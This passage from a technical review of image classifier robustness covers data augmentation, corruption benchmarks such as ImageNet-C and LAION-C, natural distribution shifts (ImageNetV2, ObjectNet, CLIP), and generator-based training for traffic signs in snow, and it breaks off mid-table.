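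AugMix lowered the corruption error for all 15 types. The biggest improvements were on contrast, from 79% to 58%, and motion blur, from 84% to 66%. The error fell by only eight points on fog and seven on brightness. The overall gain of 12.2 points depends partly on the baseline. It shrinks to 8.3 points against the mCE of 76.7% that Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported for a ResNet-50 with the same clean error.

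On CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10's small images, using a variety of operations helped most. A standard network had an error of 26.9%, which fell to 17.0% with a random policy, 13.1% with mixed chains, and 11.2% when the consistency penalty was added. Mixup, a simpler method that blends two different training photographs and their labels, lowered the error only to 22.3%. Combining augmentation methods does not always help, since AugMix with mixup had an error of 13.3%, worse than AugMix alone.

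The AugMix networks were also better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Across four networks on CIFAR-10-C, the average calibration error fell from 23.0% to 8.5%. This matters if a run-time monitor uses confidence to decide when to warn a driver, because the monitor would give no warning when the model was wrong but confident.

### Why noise training can make fog worse

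Adding random noise to training photographs is one of the simplest augmentations, and its side effects are well documented. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared it with ordinary training and AutoAugment on CIFAR-10-C:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Added noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
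| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 86.1% |

Noise training raises average accuracy by more than five points, yet it nearly triples the error rate in fog.

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above a dark road, and high frequencies are fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. Both carry information about what is in the picture. ImageNet models reached over 30% accuracy on images so heavily smoothed that only blobs of colour remained, and 50% on images containing only fine detail almost invisible to people.

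Random noise is strong relative to the fine detail in a natural image, so training on noisy images teaches the network to ignore fine detail and rely on gradual changes across the image. Fog and loss of contrast mostly alter those gradual changes, and the network no longer uses the fine detail that would have helped it.

Yin and colleagues supported this account with a separate experiment, in which they put a filter in front of a network to remove fine detail from images instead of training on noise. Accuracy with frosted glass blur rose from 56.8% to 87.7%, while accuracy in fog fell from 90.0% to 81.9%, the same trade-off as with noise training.

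The frequency explanation works well for noise and blur, but developers can't use it to work out how to prepare a model for fog. Fog is mostly low-frequency, yet when Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, its accuracy in the severest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that networks can learn to do without fine detail more easily than without gradual changes, because most of the content of natural images is in the gradual changes.

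They recommend using varied augmentation. AutoAugment improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, even with its brightness and contrast operations removed.

### Flat minima and images near the original

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) tries to explain augmentation with a general theory that doesn't refer to particular corruptions. The theory starts from the idea that a small change in the input can have the same effect as a small change in the model's parameters. For example, if a model multiplies its input x by a single parameter θ, then x = 2 and θ = 3 give an output of 6. Raising either x to 2.1 or θ to 3.15 changes the output to 6.3.

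If augmentation trains a model to have low loss on everything close to each training image, then by this equivalence the loss must also stay low when the parameters change slightly. This means the model is at a flat minimum of the loss. Earlier theoretical work links flat minima to tighter limits on the error under distribution shift.

The argument holds only if every possible altered image within some distance γ of the original has a non-zero probability of appearing in training. An augmentation that changes every image drastically produces no images close to the original, so the theory gives no reason to expect a benefit from it.

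Yoo and Yoon checked this by measuring the distances between original and altered images for five methods. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, 9.9% of AugMix's images lay within 0.5 of their originals, compared with 0.12% for PixMix, which mixes in other pictures such as fractals, and none for StyleAug, which restyles images. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix cut the error from 30.5% to 15.2%, while StyleAug made almost no difference.

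The ranking fits less well. PixMix has far fewer images near the original than AugMix, but it cut the error further, to 10.6%. On ImageNet-C, AugMix improved the score by 0.03 points in these experiments, compared with 7.86 for PixMix. Having some images near the original may matter, but having more does not reliably bring a bigger gain. AugMix's near-zero gain is also hard to reconcile with the large improvement that Hendrycks and colleagues found, which suggests that the benefit depends on how the network is trained.

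The theory's guarantee is weak for severe conditions. Its upper limit on the error includes a term for how much the training and test distributions differ, which augmentation does not reduce. If the distributions of clear and foggy photographs hardly overlap, this term alone approaches 1, so even an error rate near 100% would satisfy the limit. Mixup falls outside the theory because it changes labels as well as images.

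### When augmentations resemble the test

AugMix uses operations from AutoAugment but leaves out contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks out part of the image. It also uses no noise or blur. These exclusions keep its operations separate from the test corruptions.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this is not enough, because different operations can produce similar images. Overlaying a photograph with a copy shifted sideways by a few pixels produces what looks like motion blur, and AugMix does this whenever it mixes in a shifted copy. In a test on CIFAR-10, augmentations that moved or reshaped the image helped with motion blur even though none included blurring. Augmentations that only changed colours did not help.

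To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used a network's internal features, the numbers in its last hidden layer. They describe each alteration t by the average change it causes in these features, f(t). The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption c is

d = min ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖,

where the minimum is over 100,000 random samples a from the scheme. They use the closest sample rather than the average because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy examples was almost zero.

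They then tested all 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, combinations closer to the corruption tended to give lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was an exception.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, with severities chosen so that a standard ResNet-50 found both sets about equally hard. These are ordinary error rates, not mCE:

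| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training image. It ties with AugMix on ImageNet-C, where three of the 15 corruptions are noise, but loses most of its gain on the new set. AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain, so some of its improvement carries over to alterations quite unlike those used in training. Some also came from the resemblance between its training alterations and the ImageNet-C corruptions, so excluding overlapping operations only partly solved the problem. Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new set is probably not simply harder.

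Even the gain on new corruptions depends on which ones are in the set. If two of the ten are left out, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian score almost the same as standard training, at 57.3% and 57.2% against 57.4%, while AugMix scores 54.3%. Mintun and colleagues point out that 15 corruptions are a tiny sample of those possible, and recommend keeping a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. The four extra corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich are too similar to the main 15 for this purpose.

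Resemblance between training images and test corruptions is a problem for claims about unknown conditions, but it can be useful when the conditions are known. If a system's operational design domain (ODD) includes motion blur, developers want training images that look like motion blur. They cannot cite the resulting score as evidence of how the model handles glare. Early studies disagreed on whether success on synthetic corruptions carries over to real photographs.

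### LAION-C and training data from the web

ImageNet-C was designed for models that have not seen its corruptions in training. Researchers could reasonably expect this when they trained models on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, but current vision models are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, many of them blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found examples like the ImageNet-C corruptions by searching LAION, a large public collection of web images. A high score on ImageNet-C may now reflect training on similar images rather than an ability to handle new distortions.

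Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that rarely occur anywhere:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of them another photograph of similar colour.
- Glitched displaces horizontal strips and shifts their colours.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as bent vertical strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping figures such as stars and circles.
- Stickers pastes on patches of other images.
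- Luminance Checkerboard makes alternate squares lighter and darker.

LAION-C has 16 broad classes, such as bird and boat, with 273 photographs in each. Applying each distortion at five intensities gives about 131,000 images. On a standard measure of the difference between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it. Accuracy also varied much more between models on LAION-C, so it separates models that score almost the same on ImageNet-C.

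To check whether LAION-C is hard only because its distortions destroy the picture, Li and colleagues trained one large model directly on all six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, so most images still contain enough information to be classified. They ask others not to train on LAION-C except for this kind of analysis.

They compared 58 models with 19 people, who classified 11,400 images in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds, had another two seconds to choose one of the 16 classes, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The best models and the best people were about equal on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, although people beat every model on the strongest level of Vertical Lines. On the other three distortions, the best model did far better than people. Hendrycks and Dietterich had called the leading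 classifiers of 2019 "decidedly subhuman" at handling corruption.

The comparison favours the models somewhat, because it takes the best of 58 models for each distortion and the best of only 19 people. It also provides little direct evidence about driving in fog, because distortions such as a mosaic of other photographs do not occur on roads. LAION-C tests whether a model can cope with strange images, which is useful evidence about unforeseen conditions but cannot replace tests of the conditions listed in an ODD.

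Models and people also fail on different images. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, κ, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with the rate expected by chance. If each is right on 80% of images, they would match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% by chance. If they actually match on 84%, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. κ between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4. Even when a model has human-level accuracy, an engineer cannot assume it will classify an image correctly because a person finds it easy.

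### Corruption tests in 2026

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) also compared people with models, and found that people's accuracy varies less across distortions than models' does. One person's mistakes predict another person's mistakes better than almost any model's do.

Research has moved on to vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 of them with 49 kinds of alteration at various strengths. How bad an image looked was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. On a set of questions about everyday images, strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while mild frosted glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Enlarging the image or stretching parts of it caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42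 graded alterations did at their highest strength.

DeepCert's binary search assumes that images get harder to classify as a given alteration gets stronger. These results do not contradict that, but they do mean that an engineer cannot set limits for different conditions by eye. The sensitivity to enlargement also suggests testing the software that resizes images before they reach the model, as well as the effects of weather.

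A vision-language model can answer some questions correctly from the text alone, which can make it look more robust than it is. Saxena and colleagues correct for this by also testing models without the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B, for instance, answers 90.2% of the questions correctly with the picture and 42.0% without it, a difference of 48.2 points. The most harmful alteration to the picture lowers the model's accuracy by 30.2 points, or 63% of that difference.

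According to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), augmentation is still a dominant approach to corruption robustness, alongside combining several models and retraining the parts of a network most sensitive to corruption. Researchers also use LAION-C to test models that keep adapting after deployment, as in *Back to Source* (2026).

None of these scores measures whether a model can recognise when it should not answer. Spratling (2023) warns in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* that training a model to tolerate changes in appearance may make it more likely to give confident answers about objects it was never trained on. A sign-reading model could become more accurate in haze but also misread more advertisements as signs, so the test set also needs pictures without signs.

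## New photographs of familiar objects

Every image in ImageNet-C is an existing test photograph that software has altered. A model in use receives new photographs, which differ from the old ones in ways nobody programmed, such as the angle, the background and the particular object. Researchers call a change made by software a synthetic shift, and a difference between collections of unaltered photographs a natural shift. Studies in 2019 and 2020 measured how much natural shifts reduce accuracy, and tested whether models that are robust to synthetic shifts are also robust to natural ones.

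### ImageNetV2, a test set made to the same recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to keep the shift as small as possible. They built a second ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure. They took candidate photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for ImageNet, and kept to roughly the same upload dates. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at 48 candidates at a time and picked the ones that showed a named object. The result, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs, ten for each category. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points:

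| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet-5 Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Chance accounts for at most about one point of the drop in accuracy. The newest models lost slightly less than the old ones, but they should have lost the most if the drop came from years of tuning models on the original test photographs. Recht and colleagues cannot rule out that tuning contributed about the same amount to every model's loss.

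They think it more likely that the new photographs are slightly harder. For each photograph, they recorded the share of workers who had picked it as an example of its category. This share averages 0.73 in ImageNetV2 and 0.71 in the original test set. They then made another test set from the same candidates, using the photographs that workers picked most often (an average of 0.93), and the models did 2.1 points better on it than on the original. Both new sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet average accuracy differs between them by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks published after AlexNet. Anyone who collects verification data and keeps only the clearest photographs could inflate a model's score by a similar amount.

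### ObjectNet and household objects in odd positions

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) deliberately made the shift large in *ObjectNet*. People post photographs they want to share, so online pictures of chairs mostly show them upright and in the usual places. For ObjectNet, 5,982 workers photographed objects in their own homes. An app assigned them one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 orientations, which it displayed as a box to line the object up with. A worker might have to photograph a chair lying on its back in a bathroom. Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs, covering 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories.

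Six ImageNet models scored 40 to 45 points lower on the new photographs than on ImageNet, counting only the categories the two sets share. ResNet-152 classified 29% of the new photographs correctly. In a preliminary test, seven people correctly identified the objects present about 95% of the time.

ObjectNet records the room, rotation and camera angle of every photograph, so the loss can be traced to its causes. Accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 between the best and worst rooms and camera angles. On photographs with only the favourable settings, accuracy mostly returned to its ImageNet level. Extra training on eight ObjectNet photographs per category raised ResNet-152's accuracy only from 29% to 39%, and 64 per category raised it to 50%. On eleven other datasets, eight per category had typically added about 37 points.

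*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that it is unfair to give a classifier the whole picture instead of the part that shows the target, because many of the scenes contain several objects. This criticism explains at most some of the drop. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that a substantial drop remained in the same reanalysis after allowing for problems with the labels.

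### Effective robustness

As with corrupted images, a model may do better on new photographs simply because it is better in general. To separate this from robustness, Taori and colleagues fit a line through the results of ordinary models and ask whether a new model lies above it. For ImageNetV2, the line that Recht and colleagues found is

expected accuracy on ImageNetV2 = 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2,

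with both accuracies in per cent. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above the line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the accuracy expected from the line. Here are three invented models:

| Model | ImageNet | Expected on ImageNetV2 | Actual on ImageNetV2 | ρ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
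| A | 70.0% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 0 |
| B | 80.0% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 0 |
| C | 70.0% | 57.5% | 62.5% | 5.0 |

B scores 11.1 points higher than A on the new photographs, but this is exactly the gain expected from its higher ImageNet accuracy. C does better than expected, so it has positive effective robustness. B is still the better choice for most users because it is more accurate than C on both test sets.

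A technique can even raise ρ while making a model worse, if it lowers accuracy on the standard test set by enough. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, τ, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a technique is applied to a given model. If C is model A after some special training, τ is 62.5 − 57.5 = 5.0 points. A useful technique has to make both numbers positive. (They fit their own lines to the log-odds of accuracy, log(a/(1 − a)), instead of to accuracy itself. The straight line above is a good approximation for most ImageNet models.)

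It is not obvious why such different models should fall on a line at all. Recht and colleagues offer a toy explanation in which each photograph has a difficulty and each model a skill s. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², a model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take σ² = 1.25, so that the square root is 1.5, and let the mean difficulty rise from 0 to 0.5. A model with skill 1.2 drops from 78.8% to 68.0%, and one with skill 0.3 drops from 57.9% to 44.7%. These invented settings come close to the real results for ResNet-152 and AlexNet, and the better model loses less, as in the data. On this account, an ordinary new test set is harder for every model in the same way, and a model above the line is one for which the difficulty has risen less. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration and not as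 the true cause.

### What 204 models showed about synthetic tests

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Eighty-six of the models used a technique meant to improve robustness, such as data augmentation or adversarial training, and 30 were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. The conditions included ImageNet-C's corruptions and seven natural shifts, such as ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and sets of video frames.

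Most of the robustness techniques, including augmentation, left models on or near the line for new photographs. Among models at least as accurate as ResNet-50, the main exceptions had extra training data, and their gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it. Extra data did not always help, as one network trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below the line.

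Robustness to synthetic corruptions was a poor predictor of robustness to new photographs. Across the models with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so in a straight-line fit, corruption robustness accounts for about 6% of the variation. For resistance to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

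One exception was AugMix combined with another augmentation method, DeepAugment, which scored 11.2 points above the line on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. So augmentation can carry over to some natural shifts. Another exception was adversarially trained models, which did well at giving consistent answers across neighbouring video frames, with an average ρ of 6.7 points on one of the two video collections. But τ averaged −8.5 for the ResNet-50 versions, so a plain ResNet-50 was more accurate even on the hardest frames.

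### CLIP and the variety of training data

OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in 2021, was a much larger exception. It was trained on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained to produce similar outputs for a picture and its own caption. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a teapot" and picks the closest match, without any training on ImageNet's labels. The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), reports that the model closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, CLIP models lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy, while most models trained on ImageNet lost 12.

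CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so the source of the gain was unclear. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes:

- *The number of training images.* Taori and colleagues had already trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change.
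- *Captions during training.* Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the captions and another on the ordinary labels, using the same pictures. Both fell on roughly the same line, far below CLIP.
- *The phrases used for classification.* In over a hundred experiments, changing the phrases never raised effective robustness by more than mixing in random guesses would. (Random guessing has no accuracy to lose, so it moves any model towards a smaller drop.)
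- *The training objective.* Networks trained on ImageNet with similar matching objectives had little or no effective robustness.
- *The source of the images.* Training on 15 million varied Flickr photographs instead of ImageNet did raise effective robustness. A model that learnt from the pictures alone, and then from crude labels for 11% of them, came close to a CLIP model trained on all the captions.

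This is strong evidence that the choice of training images matters most. Captions help indirectly by letting developers use pictures from the web without paying people to label them. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to the greater diversity of the images, but their experiments compare whole collections, so they do not show which property is responsible.

### Training images that resemble the test

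A less flattering explanation is that the web already contains pictures like those in the tests. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for such pictures in LAION, the public collection of web images. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings. ImageNet's own training set has near-duplicates of only 0.04% of those drawings.

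They then removed the 8.3 million LAION images, out of about 200 million, that were closer to a test drawing than any ImageNet training image was. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the drawings, down from 50.2%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14%. Removing the images most like ObjectNet's made almost no difference to accuracy on ObjectNet. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

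The filter had a gap, however. It removed a drawing of a dog that resembled a test drawing but left millions of drawings of other things, from which a model could still learn what drawings look like. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, closed this gap by removing drawings, paintings and other renditions altogether. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, used them to build a classifier that separates photographs from renditions, and extracted 57 million photographs from LAION. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets. These are the accuracies of CLIP models trained on 57 million images each:

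| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. The proportion lost was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so there is no reason to expect that adding more photographs would make up for it. Adding a few renditions raised accuracy more than adding many photographs, although models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

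The result for new photographs is more favourable to CLIP. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a third set of difficult photographs, the models trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as those trained on everything, so variety among ordinary photographs was enough for these shifts. But nobody had removed web photographs of toppled chairs or teapots seen from above from the training data, so CLIP's gain on ObjectNet may also depend on training with such views. A developer who knows that a system will be used on unusual views should collect examples of them rather than rely on the size of a general collection.

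Many current vision-language models use CLIP or a similar network to process images. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025), a survey of large pre-trained vision models, still lists distribution shift among their weaknesses. Unusual orientation is one likely difficulty, since the models tested by Saxena and colleagues lost a lot of accuracy on upside-down pictures. Inverting a whole picture is a cruder change than photographing an overturned chair, so this result is only indirect evidence about the kind of shift found in ObjectNet.

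### When clean and shifted accuracy part

Despite the line through ordinary models, a developer who tracks only clean accuracy can miss poor performance on other kinds of images. Of the three models in the last table, the one trained only on photographs is the best on photographs and by far the worst on renditions.

Adding some kinds of training data can also raise accuracy on ImageNet without visibly raising it on ObjectNet. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added ImageNet's training images to 200 million web images, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 68.7% on ImageNet but went from 44.8% to 44.0% on ObjectNet. The fall on ObjectNet is too small to mean much, because models trained on nearly identical data ranged from 43.7% to 45.3%. On ImageNetV2, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 59.7%, but effective robustness, measured against the line given earlier, fell from about 5.4 points to 3.7.

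Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on data for a particular task, can also reduce effective robustness. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness declined almost continuously during fine-tuning. A supplier's robustness results for a general model may therefore not hold after a customer fine-tunes it, so the customer needs to repeat the tests.

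Sometimes a pattern in the results comes from how the test set was built. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, whereas above that level each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. This rapid improvement reflects how the photographs were chosen more than it reflects robustness. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) had the same problem because it used a network called EfficientNet to find difficult poses, so it separately analysed the poses that EfficientNet had classified correctly.

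Robustness to new photographs does not guarantee other kinds of robustness. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP beat the corresponding standard models on natural distribution shifts but generally not on the rest of the benchmark.

### What an analyst can conclude from a synthetic test

A model that misreads slightly blurred signs that people can read easily has a weakness, regardless of how well scores on blurred images correlate with scores on ImageNetV2. But passing a test on corrupted images does not show that a model is robust in general. A model that handles all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions may still fail on an object seen from behind, because none of the corruptions changes the viewpoint.

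When a condition is known and well modelled, however, the synthetic test is the relevant one. If an ODD allows haze up to a certain density, a haze test like DeepCert's bears directly on the requirement, unlike a photograph of a chair in a bathroom. The low correlation that Taori and colleagues found does not contradict this, because their natural shifts were not collections of foggy or snowy scenes, so the study did not test whether synthetic fog predicts performance in real fog. They say that a specific synthetic shift may predict a specific natural one, and found that brightness changes and Gaussian blur tracked the natural differences between datasets better than some other corruptions. Training on brightness changes or blur still gave no substantial effective robustness on those datasets.

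The reply holds only if the condition is "well modelled". To establish that, somebody has to compare the synthetic images with real photographs of the condition and check that the model makes similar mistakes on both. Where people can arrange the condition, a real test may cost less than expected. ObjectNet's workers took about a minute and a half per object and earned about $10 an hour. That comes to roughly $24,000 in wages for all 95,824 photographs, before the cost of building the app and checking the results. Fog and low sun are harder to arrange, and simulation may be the only way to cover their full range.

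## Traffic signs in snow and rain

DeepCert can add haze to a photograph because haze follows a simple formula, but no comparable formula can add a snowstorm to a clear photograph of a road sign. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) instead train a neural network to add the snow, using photographs with and without it. They then train the sign classifier on the network's output.

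### Learning a generator from photographs

The network, called a generator and written G(x, δ), takes a photograph x and a short list of numbers δ and produces an altered photograph. The numbers control how the condition appears, so one choice of δ may give a dusting of snow and another a blizzard. Robey and colleagues used two numbers for small images and eight for larger ones, each between −1 and 1. Unlike the haze level ε, these numbers get their meaning from training, so a higher number does not necessarily mean heavier snow.

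Training requires one collection of images with the condition and one without. The images need no labels, and the two collections do not have to show the same scenes. This helps because it is hard to photograph a street twice with only the snow changed. Robey and colleagues mostly used an existing design called MUNIT. Its encoder separates an image's content, such as which sign it shows, from everything else, such as the weather. Its decoder then combines the content with a new δ to produce the same sign in different weather. Another network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator is trained to produce images that this network cannot tell from real ones.

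### Three ways to train on generated snow

The classifier's training should make its loss small even for the worst δ:

min_θ E[max_δ ℓ(G(x, δ), y; θ)].

Here θ is the classifier's parameters, y is the correct label, ℓ is the loss and E is the average over training photographs. The inner part finds the version of each photograph that the classifier handles worst, and the outer part adjusts the classifier to do better on those versions. Training on the worst group instead finds the hardest part of the dataset.

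Finding the exact worst δ is impractical, so Robey and colleagues propose three approximations:

- Random sampling (model-based data augmentation, or MDA) draws several values of δ and trains on all the resulting images.
- Worst-of-k (model-based robust training, or MRT) draws k values and trains only on the image with the highest loss.
- Gradient search (model-based adversarial training, or MAT) calculates which way to change δ to raise the loss, takes several steps in that direction, and trains on the result.

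All three also include the loss on the original photograph. Suppose that loss is 0.1 for a photograph of a stop sign, that δ is a single number, and that three random draws give these results:

| δ | Probability given to "stop sign" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 82% | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 61% | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 1.4 |

The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the right answer. Random sampling adjusts the classifier to reduce the summed loss, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 1.4 = 2.2. Worst-of-three reduces only 0.1 + 1.4 = 1.5, so the two easier images have no effect. Gradient search might start at δ = 0 and, because the loss rises with δ, move up to δ = 0.9, where the loss is 1.6. It then reduces 0.1 + 1.6 = 1.7, using an image that was not among the random draws.

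Random sampling and worst-of-three differ less than they appear to. With this loss, training on an image raises the score of the right answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.18, 0.39 and 0.75 for the three snowy images. The hardest image therefore accounts for 57% of the total increase even under random sampling.

### Training against small pixel changes

Ordinary adversarial training solves the same kind of problem with x + δ in place of G(x, δ). There, δ contains a separate tiny change for every colour value in the image, which amounts to 3,072 numbers for a 32 × 32 photograph. These changes are far too small to produce snow, whereas a generator can produce it by changing eight numbers.

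Researchers disagreed for some time about whether adversarial training helps with natural conditions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that it can make models much less robust to corruptions, especially fog and loss of contrast. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found that its effect depends heavily on the size of the pixel changes used in training. On CIFAR-10-C, a network with standard training had an accuracy of 74.5%. Adversarial training raised this to 82.7% with changes of up to 1/255, or one brightness step, but lowered it to 73.8% with the usual limit of 8/255. On 100 ImageNet categories, even a well-chosen limit raised accuracy only from 47.5% to 47.7%.

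Adversarial training can also increase a model's reliance on backgrounds. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) explains this with a simple linear model. An attacker with a fixed total budget does less damage when the model uses both the object and its background, because the attacker must spread the budget over more features. Training against the attacker therefore favours using the background. Relying on the background fails when familiar objects appear in unfamiliar places.

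In tests of 20 adversarially trained networks, accuracy on ImageNet-C, where the backgrounds stay the same, fell roughly in proportion to clean accuracy. It fell further on ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects in unusual rooms and positions. In another test, a standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when backgrounds were replaced with ones from other classes instead of ones from the same class, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9%.

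The effect does not always occur. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows mathematically, and with simulated data, that training on images with small pixel changes can reduce a model's reliance on the background if the link between background and label is only moderately strong. It can also help when the link is very strong, if the object is easy to recognise. An engineer who uses adversarial training for security therefore still has to test the model in the relevant weather.

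### What the generator had already seen

Many of the experiments with generators use CURE-TSR, a dataset of more than two million images of 14 kinds of traffic sign. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (*CURE-TSR*, 2017) cropped the signs from Belgian street videos and a driving simulator. The dataset has 12 kinds of difficult condition, each at five severities.

The snow and rain are simulated. Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019), in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, describe how they added them to the street videos with Adobe After Effects, a video-editing program. Snow is a white glow with up to 140,000 falling particles, and rain is a bluish tint with up to 100,000 drops. The researchers set the severities by eye. Severity 1 has no visible effect on the signs, while severity 5 makes small and distant ones nearly impossible to see. A generator trained on these images learns to imitate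 a video effect rather than real weather, and a test on CURE-TSR measures how well the classifier handles the same effect.

Robey and colleagues varied how closely the generator's training images matched the test images. In one experiment, they trained the generator only on images at severities 0 (clear) and 2, then tested the classifier at severities 3 to 5. At severity 5, worst-of-ten training gave 70.7% accuracy in snow and 74.8% in rain. Ordinary training gave 60.9% and 66.9%, even though it had the advantage of labelled images at severity 2. In snow at severity 3, the gain from worst-of-ten training was only 1.5 points.

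They also tried taking the snow from a different dataset. These are accuracies on snowy CURE-TSR signs:

| Training | Source of the generator's snow | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
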